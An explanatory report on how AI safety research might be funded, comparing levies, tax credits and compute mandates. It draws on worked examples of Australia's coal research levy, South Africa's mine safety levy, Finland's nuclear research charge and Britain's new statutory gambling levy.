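# Paying for AI safety research: industry levies, competitive grants and grant reporting

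## Why research on hazards is underfunded, and who can be made to pay

An industry levy is a compulsory charge on firms in one industry, raised for a stated purpose. Australia introduced one on wine grapes in 1929 to pay for research and marketing that no single grower had reason to buy. By 2023 the country's governments ran 248 levies, which raised about A$11 billion a year, according to *Towards Levyathan?* (2023), a stocktake by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body. Farm levies, which pay mainly for research and marketing, raised A$0.6 billion of that. Some governments also charge industries that create a hazard, such as coal mining, nuclear power and gambling, and spend part of the money on research into that hazard.

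Recent proposals would extend charges of this kind to artificial intelligence (AI). AI models are programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training and running them takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models. AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against human intentions. Whether a levy is a good way to pay for this research depends on why companies do too little of it on their own and how each way of paying changes what they do.

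### Two reasons for too little research

A factory owner has to pay for steel and labour, so buys only as much as the factory can use. The owner pays nothing for the smoke, which harms the neighbours instead. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it a negative externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. A firm that does not pay for its smoke gains little from limiting it or from researching how to make less of it.

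Knowledge has the opposite problem, because people who did not pay for it also benefit. Any number of people can use the same finding, and it is hard to keep the results of basic research from anyone. A good with both properties is called a public good. Romer (1993), in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, put the return to society on research and similar investments at 30 to 50 per cent, well above what the firms doing it earn. Romer also warned that such estimates are far too rough to show which field should get additional funding.

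Research on a hazard suffers from both problems. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, conclude that markets leave pollution-reducing technology "doubly underprovided". They acknowledge that firms sometimes overspend on research to take profits from each other, but judge from the evidence that the spillovers outweigh this effect.

A small example shows the public-good half of the problem. Suppose ten firms use the same hazardous process, and a study costing 10 would show them how to run it more safely. The result is worth 2 to each firm, or 20 in all. A firm that bought the study alone would spend 10 to gain 2, so no firm does. If all ten split the cost, each pays 1 and comes out 1 ahead. But a firm does better still if the other nine pay about 1.11 each, because they still gain and it gets 2 for nothing. Paying is still worthwhile if only six firms share the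 cost (at five they break even), so up to four could hold out, hoping the rest will go ahead. If more than four do, the study doesn't happen. A compulsory charge of 1 per firm prevents this free-riding.

The Productivity Commission points out that two or three firms can reach a voluntary agreement and check that everyone keeps to it, but several hundred cannot. Because there are so few frontier developers, free-riding alone is a fairly weak argument for a levy on AI.

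The externality is a stronger reason for underfunding than free-riding. Suppose the study instead costs 30, is still worth 2 to each of the ten firms, and spares people outside the industry harm worth 40. The study's benefits total 60, but the firms receive only 20 of that, so they would vote it down even if each could trust the others to pay. An industry agreement can solve free-riding, but it gives the firms no reason to count the benefit to outsiders.

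### Ways of paying

The government can pay for the study out of general taxation, which is cheap to administer. The Productivity Commission estimates that collecting A$100 costs the Australian Taxation Office A$0.57, compared with an average of A$0.92 for the farm levies and A$7.42 for the levy on buffalo slaughter. The expense comes from having many small payers. A levy on five large banks raises more than A$1.4 billion a year and costs the tax office about A$150,000. General taxation also suits research whose benefits spread widely, but it does not change the position of the firms that create the hazard, which get their answer free and carry on as before. Donations have the same weakness, since a philanthropist who pays for the original study in effect gives the ten firms 20. They also make the budget depend on the donors' interests and fortunes.

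In a voluntary industry fund, people who know the process choose the projects, and members pay only for work they expect to use and can leave. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research among AI companies to escape a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts corners because its rivals do. Members of such a fund could well pay for the study that costs 10, but they have no reason to pay for the one that costs 30.

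A compulsory levy also charges producers who would not contribute voluntarily. Under a 1937 American law, growers of a crop can vote to charge themselves, and the charge typically takes effect when two-thirds of them, or the growers of two-thirds of the output, agree. Romer wanted to open this arrangement to any industry. He reasoned that sharing the cost of research is a separate problem from choosing the projects, and that governments are good at sharing the cost because they can compel payment, while markets are better at choosing projects because those that fail lose their funding.

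Payers who control a levy tend to set it too low and choose projects that pay off too soon. Alston's *The 'Domain' for Levy-Funded Research and Extension*, a paper on Australian dairy farming, attributes this to farmers' doubts that they will get back their share of the benefits, some of which take 20 years or more to arrive. It suggests that the government match what the industry raises. Australia does this, but the Productivity Commission's 2011 inquiry, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*, found the public contribution too generous, because farmers had sound financial reasons to pay for much of the research themselves.

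Who should pay is also a question of fairness. Alston would leave research to private firms where one firm captures the gain, charge a levy where the gain stays within the industry, and use general taxes where it goes mostly to outsiders. Under that rule, a levy should not fund most research on public hazards. Yet Alston accepts levy funding for research on pollution that comes specifically from dairy farms. That exception rests on a different principle, that an industry should pay because it creates the risk, whoever benefits. The Productivity Commission found both principles in one Australian plan for keeping out pests and diseases, which charged importers as "risk creators" and farmers as beneficiaries, and warned that mixing them can cause difficulties. A levy on AI developers for safety research would rest almost wholly on the principle that those who create a risk should pay.

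Regulated firms pay regulatory fees to fund the body that oversees them. Australia's financial regulator recovers the previous year's costs this way, according to the accountancy magazine INTHEBLACK. Such fees build the cost of oversight into the price of the product, which is sensible where the product needs a lot of oversight to be safe. They pay for inspectors, but fund research only if the law provides for it. They also give firms an interest in how their regulator works. Romer recalls that American drug companies once persuaded the Food and Drug Administration to raise its fees, on the understanding that the agency would hire more evaluators and decide faster.

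With a tax credit, the firm chooses the research and the public pays part of the cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group in Washington, proposed a credit of 25 per cent for AI security research and responsible development in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). In the ten-firm example, that credit would cut a single firm's cost for the study from 10 to 7.5, but the firm would gain only 2, so it would need a credit of at least 80 per cent to fund the study. Credits work on research that a firm already finds nearly worthwhile, so they risk paying for work that would have happened anyway. The proposal guards against this by requiring a company to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

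Finally, the law can require each firm to do its own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project that would reserve a minimum share of a developer's compute for transparent safety research. No one has to collect money or judge applications. But ten firms that each spend a tenth of what a large study costs will not produce that study, and may well produce ten copies of a smaller one. Each firm also has a strong incentive to relabel work it was already doing.

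Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a single insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would fund safety research to reduce its losses, which places the scheme between a duty and a levy. Trout concedes that an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products.

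### Raising money and changing behaviour

A research levy only has to raise money, whereas a corrective charge is meant to reduce a harmful activity by making it more expensive. The corrective rate should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, which can be very different from the rate needed to fund research. Suppose the ten firms make 1,000 units a year between them, and each unit does 0.5 of harm to outsiders. A charge of 0.01 per unit covers the study that costs 10, but it is too small to make any firm rebuild its process. The corrective rate is 0.5, fifty times higher, and raises 500 a year if output holds steady. If the firms then find a harmless way to make 90% of their units, and the charge applies only to the rest, revenue falls to 50. The charge has reduced the harm as intended, but a research programme that budgeted for 500 is now 450 short.

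A levy meant to raise money should also be charged on something firms cannot easily reduce, whereas one meant to correct behaviour should be charged on something they can reduce by behaving better. The Productivity Commission therefore regards a levy as an ordinary tax unless a firm's bill falls directly as its harm falls. Firms and their customers may also reduce the bill in ways that help nobody. For example, Australian states with different landfill charges kept adjusting them to stop people from driving waste across the border to a cheaper dump.

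Economists usually answer that two market failures need two instruments. A column in Grist applies this rule to climate change, citing studies in which a carbon price combined with support for research costs less than either alone. A government can still spend part of the revenue from a corrective charge on research, provided that the research budget does not depend on the hazard continuing. For AI, the harder part is setting the corrective rate, which, unlike the rate of a levy meant only to raise money, requires an estimate of marginal harm. Faivre and Cen note that such estimates are often difficult to make, and nobody has a credible figure for how much one more training run adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

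### From the charge to the report

Funding research through a levy and publicly reporting on it takes six steps. Romer proposes a way to handle each, using an imaginary industry of widget makers as an example.

| Step | What it settles | The widget industry |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The quantity on which firms pay | Domestic sales of widgets, imports included |
| Rate | The charge per unit of the base | 1 per cent, after a vote of the firms; a legal ceiling of about 2 per cent |
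| Collector | Who gathers the money and checks the payments | Investment boards take the money directly; an industry association audits |
| Fund-holder | Who keeps the money and answers for it | Competing non-profit boards, with each firm choosing where its share goes |
| Award | Which projects get money, and who decides | Each board decides, but only for work open to the whole industry |
| Report | What payers and the public learn afterwards | Boards disclose all their activities; unhappy firms switch boards or vote to end the charge |

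A firm that pays a charge may not bear the cost itself, because it can pass the charge on through higher prices or lower wages. Economists call the final distribution of the cost the charge's incidence. Higher prices help a corrective charge work by reducing demand for the harmful product, but under a research levy they simply mean that customers are paying for the research.

### Where AI fits badly

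AI safety research includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. It also includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, looking for ways to get useful work out of a model that nobody trusts, and trying to work out what the numbers inside a model compute (mechanistic interpretability). Trout separates the steady refinement of established methods, which companies do a lot of, from exploratory research, which has upfront costs and produces results that spread to competitors.

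The evidence that companies underfund this work is uneven and depends on the kind of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI provider selling to several competing firms. Competition led those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider was prone to spend too little, because its customers did not pay it for the full benefit. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output, but not catastrophes.

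Trout makes a similar distinction. Companies work hard to stop their models from making things up because this wins customers, but protection against a rare disaster wins hardly any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise predicts too little investment where harm to third parties is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Direct measurements of underinvestment are scarcer than these arguments. Trout relies on press accounts of rushed safety tests and on a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey is evidence of opinion more than of spending.

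The larger difficulty for a levy is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Most of the economy can use it, and its benefits and harms depend on the use. This makes the first step, choosing a base for the levy, difficult. A levy on coal mines can be charged per tonne, but the possible bases for AI are compute, electricity, revenue and tokens (the units of text, each roughly a short word, that companies use to measure and price the use of a language model), and none of these tracks danger very closely. A thousand tokens can contain a recipe or a plan for a cyberattack. The boundary of the industry is also unclear. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine's results counts as AI use if those results later help to train a model.

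Collection might be easy with so few large payers, but the last three steps are harder. Growers can monitor the body that holds their levy and, in many schemes, vote to end the charge. The people AI might harm don't belong to a single industry and have no such vote, and the developers who would pay have a commercial interest in what the researchers study.

Funders then have to define what counts as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy, governance and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values). Much of this work also improves products, so a grant may pay for something a developer wanted anyway.

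Reporting may be the hardest step. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model, but its argument depends on how much protection a given amount of research provides, which nobody knows. A mining programme can at least compare injuries before and after. The worst outcomes that AI safety researchers are trying to prevent have not happened, so a report that none occurred this year would not show whether the grants had worked.

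## How levies on coal mines and nuclear plants are calculated

How a levy is calculated affects how steadily the money arrives and what a firm can do to pay less. Australian coal producers pay for research by the tonne, and Finnish nuclear operators pay by the size of their reactors. South African mines used to pay partly according to how many people were injured in them, so a fall in injuries would cut the research budget.

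### Australia: five cents a tonne

Australia's black coal producers have run a joint research programme, the Australian Coal Industry's Research Program (ACARP), since 1992. According to ACARP, every producer pays 5 cents per tonne of saleable coal. Australia has produced roughly 400 million tonnes a year in recent years, which would bring in about A$20 million annually. Producers already weigh their coal to sell it, so the charge needs no estimate of risk and leaves little to dispute.

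The rate was already 5 cents a tonne when International Coal News' *ACARP announces 2006 projects* reported a budget of A$13 million for that year's round, which corresponds to 260 million tonnes. With inflation at 2.5 per cent a year, 5 cents loses almost 40 per cent of its value in two decades. On that assumption, A$20 million today buys slightly less research than A$13 million did then, even though Australia now mines about 50 per cent more coal. The producers own and manage the programme as well as paying for it, and this history fits Alston's warning that payers who control a levy tend to set it too low. They may also simply think they have enough research. Individual companies contribute extra money to projects they like, which brought the 2006 round to A$27.2 million.

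Each year ACARP receives about 200 proposals and funds about 50. It runs the competition in two stages so that unsuccessful applicants waste less work. According to ACARP's *Research Funding*, the 2026 call for proposals is on 21 March, and short proposals are due by 29 April. Under the rules in ACARP's *Research Priorities 2022* (2022), a short proposal could be at most six pages long and needed no detailed budget, CVs or letters of commitment. Technical committees rank these proposals mainly on how important the problem is and how credible the approach looks. In July they invite the better applicants to write a long proposal by 19 August, and the winners hear in mid-December, almost nine months after the call.

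Applicants must explain how the results will help the Australian coal industry, in dollars if possible. The programme encourages any project that a mine site strongly supports and several operations want. This gives the research a good chance of reaching people who can use it, but it also means that safety is only part of what the levy funds. For underground mines, the 2026 priorities include explosions, dust and roof collapses, as well as faster tunnelling and more reliable equipment. Another committee funds research that helps to sell Australian coal. It had A$1 million in 2006, when 25 underground projects received just over half of the whole budget.

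ACARP pays for research on water pollution, dust and noise near mines because coal producers need the consent of governments and neighbours to keep mining. Otherwise, an industry fund has little reason to study harm to outsiders. ACARP's committee on greenhouse gases considers only emissions from producing coal, not the far larger emissions from burning it.

### South Africa: paying for injuries

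In South Africa, the research money goes to the Mine Health and Safety Council, a public body in which the state, employers and unions take part. The Department of Minerals and Energy's *Regulations Relating to the Payment of Levies by Mines* (2006) made the Chief Inspector of Mines responsible for charging the mines. The inspector uses criteria from the council to determine each mine's health and safety risk, then bills the employer based on that risk. The money goes into an account reserved for research, safety promotion and the programme's running costs. According to Kabe's *New Levy Model* (2019), a presentation for the council, 894 mines were paying the levy in 2019.

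Under the old formula, a mine's levy depended on its average workforce in the previous year and its accident record over three years. The Mine Health and Safety Council's *New Levy Model* (2019) describes the accident record as the number of fatal and reportable injuries, while Kabe describes it as the days lost to accidents. Each part of the formula had a single rate for all mines, regardless of what they mined.

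Part of the levy is based on accidents, so a mine with more injuries pays more, which gives it a financial reason to prevent them. That part would raise nothing if the mines reached the target of zero harm that the government, employers and unions set in 2014. The mines would still need research, because new machinery brings new dangers and lung disease from dust can take decades to appear.

An imaginary industry with 100,000 workers and 1,000 injuries a year illustrates the effect. It needs R50 million (rand) a year for research. Half comes from a charge of R250 per worker and half from R25,000 per injury, based on average annual injuries over the latest three years. Injuries then fall by 200 a year until there are none, while the workforce stays the same. The last column shows a levy on injuries alone, at R50,000 each.

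| Year | Injuries that year | Three-year average | Income from workers and injuries | Income from injuries alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | R50 million | R50 million |
| 2 | 600 | 800 | R45 million | R40 million |
| 4 | 200 | 400 | R35 million | R20 million |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | R30 million | R10 million |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | R25 million | R0 |

South Africa's levy had two parts, so if mines had no accidents, it would have lost only the income from the accident part. The three-year average delays that loss but doesn't prevent it. Injuries can also fall fast enough to disrupt a single year's budget. Bizcommunity reported that injuries in South African mines fell from 2,181 in 2023 to 1,841 in 2024. A levy based on each year's injuries, without averaging, would have lost 16 per cent of its income.

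To keep revenue steady, the rate would have to rise as injuries fall. In year 5 of the example, the charge would have to be R125,000 per injury, five times the original rate, to bring in the same R25 million. A few unlucky mines would then pay for half the research budget, and every mine would have a stronger reason not to report an injury. A levy on reported AI incidents would have the same problems.

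The council also complained that the old levy did not reward mines with a good record. This is only partly right. A mine with fewer accidents did pay less, but the reward came slowly because a bad year stayed in the calculation for three years. A mine also got no credit for reducing dust or noise.

### The new South African formula

The replacement levy is based on each mine's production and workforce in the previous year. Rates vary by commodity, so minerals that are more dangerous to mine can have higher rates. Production is included because a levy on workers alone favours mines that replace them with machines. Kabe's slides list a balance between mechanised and other mines among the new levy's advantages.

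The council describes 90 per cent of the levy as fixed and 10 per cent as variable. "Fixed" appears to mean that this part does not depend on the mine's safety record, since the amount still changes with production and employment. A mine can earn rebates of up to 10 per cent, half for health and half for safety. According to Kabe, a mine qualifies for the health rebate if its tuberculosis rate is below the national rate. It qualifies for the safety rebate if it goes a year without a death or serious injury.

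This largely solves the revenue problem. If every mine in the imaginary industry earned the full rebate, the council would still collect R45 million, compared with R25 million under the old formula. But mines have a much weaker incentive to reduce injuries. A typical mine in that industry that eliminated its injuries would eventually have halved its bill under the old levy, but would save 5 per cent through the new safety rebate.

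The all-or-nothing test for the safety rebate also favours small mines. Suppose that four in every 1,000 workers suffer a serious injury each year, at random. A mine with 50 workers has an 82 per cent chance of having no serious injuries that year, while an equally careful mine with 1,000 workers has a chance of less than 2 per cent. A mine loses the year's rebate after its first serious injury, so further injuries that year don't affect the rebate. A rebate based on the rate of injuries per worker, compared with similar mines, would avoid much of this.

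The council planned to introduce the new formula by 31 March 2020. Almost a year later, the Mine Health and Safety Council's *Strategic Plan 2021/22 to 2024/25* (2021) still described it as being in a pilot phase and listed industry resistance as a threat. In the Mine Health and Safety Council's *Annual Report 2022/2023 Financial Year*, the chairperson explained that billing data sometimes arrived as late as November, and that the council might use the previous year's production figures to avoid the delay. Because the old formula did not use production figures, the council seems to have been using the new one for actual bills by that financial year.

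That year the council received R58.7 million, which was 53 per cent of what it had billed and below its target of R78.4 million. Kabe had put the collection rate at 94 per cent in 2019. Late data may explain part of the drop. The council had wanted a formula that used easily available information, and it was still reviewing the formula in 2023.

### Finland: paying for the size of the reactor

Finland charges nuclear plants by nominal thermal power, which is the most heat a reactor produces in normal operation. About a third of that heat becomes electricity. A levy on injuries would make even less sense for nuclear plants than for coal mines, because the worst nuclear accidents are extremely rare. It would raise almost nothing for decades, and then a company that a disaster had probably just ruined would owe an enormous amount.

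The 2003 law that created the charge set it at €220 a year per megawatt of thermal power, according to Finnish Parliament records. A later amendment raised it to €570 for 2016 to 2020 and lowered it to €390 for 2021 to 2025, according to Finlex, the government's online collection of laws. At the €390 rate, a reactor that can produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, or about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would pay €1.17 million a year, even if it were shut for repairs the whole year. If it ran 90 per cent of the time, the charge would come to about 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour.

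Companies start paying before a nuclear plant opens, when they have only a construction licence or even just the government's approval in principle for the project. This is reasonable, because the regulator has to understand a design before it can decide whether the plant may run.

The charge belongs to Chapter 7a of the Nuclear Energy Act. SAFIR2022's *The Finnish Research Programme on Nuclear Power Plant Safety 2019* explains that the chapter aims to ensure the authorities have enough expertise to work out quickly how serious an unexpected safety problem is. Before the levy, Finland relied on voluntary spending to maintain this expertise. A government paper in the records of the Finnish Parliament put nuclear research at about €30 million a year, with power companies directly funding over 80 per cent of it. It added that such expertise takes years to build. A regulator in that position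 depends on the companies it oversees to keep funding the knowledge it needs to check their work.

The levy goes to the National Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which is outside the state budget and has a separate part for research. The other, much larger part, about €2.8 billion, is for waste disposal and dismantling old plants. The Finnish Parliament's *Riksdagens svar 115/2003 rd* (2003) made it a condition that the research money be kept separate from the waste money. Under an amendment, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki ydinenergialain muuttamisesta* (2021), a government-appointed board decides on research grants above €200,000.

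In 2023 the research part collected about €7.84 million and granted just over €8.0 million to projects, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland (2024). The income includes a contribution to waste research from the organisations that produce nuclear waste. Administration cost about €0.57 million, or roughly 7 per cent of spending.

The grants go to SAFER2028, a six-year programme that began in 2023. It merged the earlier programmes on reactor safety (SAFIR) and nuclear waste (KYT), partly to include subjects that neither had covered, such as the temporary storage of spent fuel. VTT, a state-owned research centre, coordinates the programme. Its *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear energy in Finland* gives total funding as more than €10 million a year, including the research organisations' own contributions, and the expected number of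 researchers as more than 150. Anyone can apply for a grant, and a deputy director of the nuclear regulator chairs the management team. In Australia, by contrast, the companies that pay the levy run the programme.

Before the merger, the ministry asked six experts from Finland and five other countries to review the two older programmes. In *SAFIR2022 Program, KYT2022 Program and SAFER2028 Draft Framework External Evaluation Report*, Dubois, Ek and colleagues (2022) praised the technical quality of the research and found "a remarkable level of scientific output for a modest stream of funding". The people who used the research valued the programmes mainly as a source of new experts for regulating nuclear power and waste.

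The reviewers also criticised some projects for covering well-established fields, where another study might add little to knowledge or safety, although such work still trained new researchers. They found that small projects tended to spend too much of their money on administration. The review is good evidence on the quality of the research, because the reviewers could read it and question the researchers. It is weaker evidence on the usefulness of the research, which they judged largely from interviews with people who benefit from the programmes.

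On 12 March 2026, the Finnish government submitted a bill to replace the 1987 act (World Nuclear News, *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*), and Parliament passed it (Finnish Parliament, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The €390 rate is not a reliable guide to what operators pay now, because it was set only up to 2025 and Parliament had already reworded Chapter 7a in 2021. The new act requires operators to improve safety when operating experience and safety research justify it and the changes are reasonably practicable. Companies can therefore be required to make improvements because of research they fund, which is a reason not to let them choose all the projects.

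### What each base encourages

| Levy | How a firm can pay less | What happens to income as safety improves |
|---|---|---|
| ACARP | Produce less coal | No change |
| South Africa, old formula | Have fewer injuries, report fewer, or employ fewer people | The accident part shrinks towards zero |
| South Africa, new formula | Employ fewer people, produce less, or earn a rebate | Falls by 10 per cent at most |
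| Finland | Close a reactor or drop a planned one | No change |

The Australian and Finnish levies do not reward careful operators. A coal mine that halves its accidents still pays 5 cents a tonne, and a badly run reactor pays the same as a well-run one of equal size. The levies are also too small to discourage production. On coal that sells for A$100 a tonne, 5 cents is 0.05 per cent of the price. In both countries, pressure to operate safely has to come from regulation, liability and firms' own interest in avoiding accidents.

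Both of these bases can shrink. Income from coal will fall if Australia mines less of it, just when the industry needs more research on closing mines and managing the land and water left behind. Finland's income is steady from year to year because capacity hardly changes, but it drops suddenly when a large reactor closes. The old South African formula had a worse problem, because its income would have fallen if the research had succeeded. A fund can prepare for a decline in output or capacity by building up a reserve, and a regulator usually knows well in advance when a reactor will close.

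### Did the research make mines and reactors safer?

Deaths in South African mines fell from 81 in 2018 to 51 in 2019, according to the council's strategic plan. MTE Expos reported 49 in 2022, 55 in 2023 and a record low of 42 in 2024. The council cites the long-term decline as evidence of its impact. Kabe's slides present the fall in deaths alongside research spending of more than half a billion rand on 492 completed projects.

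The same strategic plan undermines this claim. It records that the government, employers and unions had found the spread of research results to the coalface "unsatisfactory and unmeasured" since the council began work in 1997, and that the council set up a Centre of Excellence to improve it. If nobody measured whether miners and managers used the findings, the fall in deaths cannot show that the findings saved lives. The plan also mentions earlier worries that the safety record did not reflect the effort and money put into it. If years of disappointing figures did not count as proof that research failed, it is hard to treat falling deaths as proof that it works.

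There are many other possible reasons for the fall in deaths. The Minerals Council South Africa, which represents mining companies, credited the 2024 record to cooperation across the industry and programmes it had developed with its members. Gold mines, whose shafts are very deep and dangerous, employ far fewer people than they did in the 1990s, and that alone would reduce deaths. Machines have replaced workers in some of the most hazardous places, and inspectors can close a dangerous section of a mine without new research.

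Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If deaths were independent, a country that expected 50 a year would often see 43 or 57 by chance alone, and real deaths vary more because one accident can kill several people. The fall from 55 to 42 between 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The 16 per cent fall in injuries is much too large to explain by chance in the same way, but that figure does not show what caused the fall.

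A better test would follow one research finding into use. In 2022/23, for example, South Africa brought in a regulation on trackless mobile machinery, such as the loaders and trucks that drive around a mine, after advice from the council. An evaluator could check whether deaths involving those vehicles then fell faster than deaths from falling rock, which the regulation does not address. Comparing mines that adopted the safety measures early with similar mines that adopted them late would be better still. Even a clear result would show only that the regulation worked. To credit the levy, the evaluator would also need to show that levy-funded research had changed what the regulation required or brought it in sooner.

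ACARP describes itself as highly successful and publishes what its projects produced, but someone still has to find out which mines changed their practice as a result and whether fewer people were hurt.

Even the better test would not work in Finland, where reactors are too few and serious accidents too rare to compare. Under the law, though, the regulator should have experts available when it needs them, and that is easier to check. An evaluator could count how many of the people the programme trained now work for the regulator, or give the regulator a surprise safety problem and see how quickly and well its experts assess it. Dubois and colleagues did neither, and they had no comparison with what would have happened if Finland had kept relying on voluntary funding.

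## Britain's gambling levy: from donations to a compulsory charge

Britain's gambling levy, much newer than the charges on coal mines and reactors, began in April 2025. It replaced a system in which gambling companies decided how much to give and who received it. The levy brought a small group of researchers far more public money than they had ever had, and started an argument about whether they could still work with the companies that pay the levy.

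### The voluntary system

To keep their licences, gambling companies used to have to donate each year to organisations that research, prevent or treat gambling harm. But the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, had no legal power to set an amount, so a company could comply by giving very little. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), many companies did not pay their fair share, and the four largest provided the vast majority of the money.

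The sums were also unpredictable. In August 2019, five large operators promised to give more. Almost a year later the extra money had not arrived, and their trade association announced that it would go to a different charity, GambleAware, without saying why. In *Open letter from UK based academic scientists to the secretaries of state*, Wardle, Banks and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody could plan long-term work on this basis. They also argued that companies influence research simply by choosing whom to fund. Of the letter's 48 signatories, 17 declared that they had received money from GambleAware.

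Doubts about independence also kept people out of the field. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that many universities, researchers and clinicians had rules against accepting money through this route. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review, found very little British research on treatment. Some academics blame the lack of a levy, but the public research councils had also shown little interest in the subject.

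### Who pays, and how much

Ministers had been able to impose a levy since the Gambling Act of 2005. The one they finally introduced is a percentage of a company's gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the winnings the company pays out. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* gives these rates:

| Type of gambling | Rate on the previous year's yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
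| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and machine suppliers | 0.1% |
| Charity lotteries | 0.1% of what is left after prizes and good causes |

The government charged online companies more because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling, and because businesses with premises have higher running costs and so are less able to pay. Public health groups objected that much harmful gambling also happens in premises, and wanted charges based on the harm each company causes. The government replied that gambling harm is too complex for that principle to be applied strictly. It couldn't exempt charity lotteries, because the Act requires every licence holder to pay, so it gave them the lowest rate. The National Lottery operates under a separate law and doesn't pay the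 levy.

An earlier version of the levy had a special category for the four largest operators, which had already promised to donate 1 per cent. They objected that this would penalise them for their past generosity, and the government dropped the category. Basing a compulsory charge on past donations would also give companies in other industries a reason not to donate.

The government first decided how much the levy should raise, £90 million to £100 million a year, based on the cost of comparable projects in other areas of health. The rates it first proposed would have raised about £84 million, so it increased them slightly. It acknowledged that it did not have enough evidence to work out how much money the problem needed, or to make the industry cover the full cost of the harm, so the levy is a way to raise money rather than a corrective charge.

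Suppose the customers of an online casino stake £500 million in a year and win back £480 million. The casino's yield is £20 million, and it owes a levy of 1.1 per cent of that, or £220,000. The casino also has to pay for staff, advertising and other taxes out of its yield. If that leaves a profit of £4 million before the levy, the levy takes 5.5 per cent of it.

A bookmaker with one shop takes £1.5 million in bets and pays out £1.3 million. Its yield is £200,000, so at 0.5 per cent it owes £1,000. If it also runs a betting website with a yield of £50,000, it owes another £550, because each licence has its own rate and the website's is 1.1 per cent.

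Neither business can reduce its bill by treating customers better, unless it also wins less money from them. New Zealand's levy comes closer to charging for harm, because it sets a separate rate for each of four types of gambling, based partly on how many people seek help for problems with that type. But that formula depends on people seeking help, as South Africa's old mining levy depended on mines reporting injuries.

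The government planned to exempt licence holders with a yield below £500,000, which would have spared a bookmaker with one shop. It dropped the plan after finding that about 80 per cent of licence holders would pay nothing. A limit of £100,000 would have exempted roughly as many, so about four in five licence holders owe at most £1,100 a year. Now only those owing £10 or less are exempt. Spreading the charge this widely is fair, but it adds many invoices and raises very little extra money. The extra work may be small, since licence holders must already report their yield to the Commission.

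Companies must pay the levy by 1 October each year, and they need to pay it to keep their licences, according to Amusement Network's *Concern Over Statutory RET Levy*. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, almost 20 per cent more than the top of the government's range. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* puts the industry's yield at £16.4 billion in 2024-25, so the levy took about 0.7 per cent of it. Because the charge is a percentage of revenue, it should keep up with inflation better than the Australian coal levy, which has stayed at 5 cents a tonne for two decades. But if research led to rules that limited the losses of the heaviest gamblers, revenue would fall and the research budget would shrink with it.

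### Dividing the money

The Gambling Commission collects the levy, and public bodies decide how to spend it. Half goes to the National Health Service in England and to the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment. Another 30 per cent pays for prevention, which in England is the job of the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, part of the health department. The remaining 20 per cent is for research. Most of that goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national body that includes the public research councils, and the Commission keeps a small part for its own studies. A board of government representatives oversees the system. Unlike coal producers in Australia, gambling companies do not choose the projects.

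The law restricts the levy money to work on gambling harm, but the regulations that created the levy do not fix the 20-30-50 split. The government set the split as policy and plans to review it by 2030. It had consulted on giving research between 10 and 20 per cent, and chose 20.

Arguments about who gets the money continued after companies stopped making the decisions. In April 2026, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that officials had refused prevention grants to some independent charities on vague grounds, while approving older charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. The article argues the independent charities' case and does not give the officials' side. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the health department added seven organisations to the fund in November, bringing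 the total to 40.

### A small field gets a large budget

UKRI and the Commission had £22.1 million for research in 2025-26, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. A fifth of £120 million would be £24 million, and UKRI did not explain the difference.

The research councils gave gambling research about £2 million between 2019 and the start of the levy. The new budget is more than 60 times as much per year. Funding for the field as a whole grew by less than that, because many researchers had also received money from GambleAware, a charity that was about to close.

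UKRI blames the low status of gambling research for the small number of researchers. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, 2025) that good colleagues would never do gambling research because of the risk to their reputations. A government can increase a budget in a year, but training researchers takes much longer. Until enough researchers are trained, the funder has to give established researchers more money than they can use well, pay newcomers to learn, or spend slowly.

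UKRI began by funding 32 rapid evidence reviews, which summarise existing studies and identify gaps, at up to £50,000 each for six months' work. According to UKRI's list of awards, 27 different people lead them, so the money reached beyond a handful of specialists. Some of the reviews may overlap, since four are about gambling and sport and two are about cryptocurrency.

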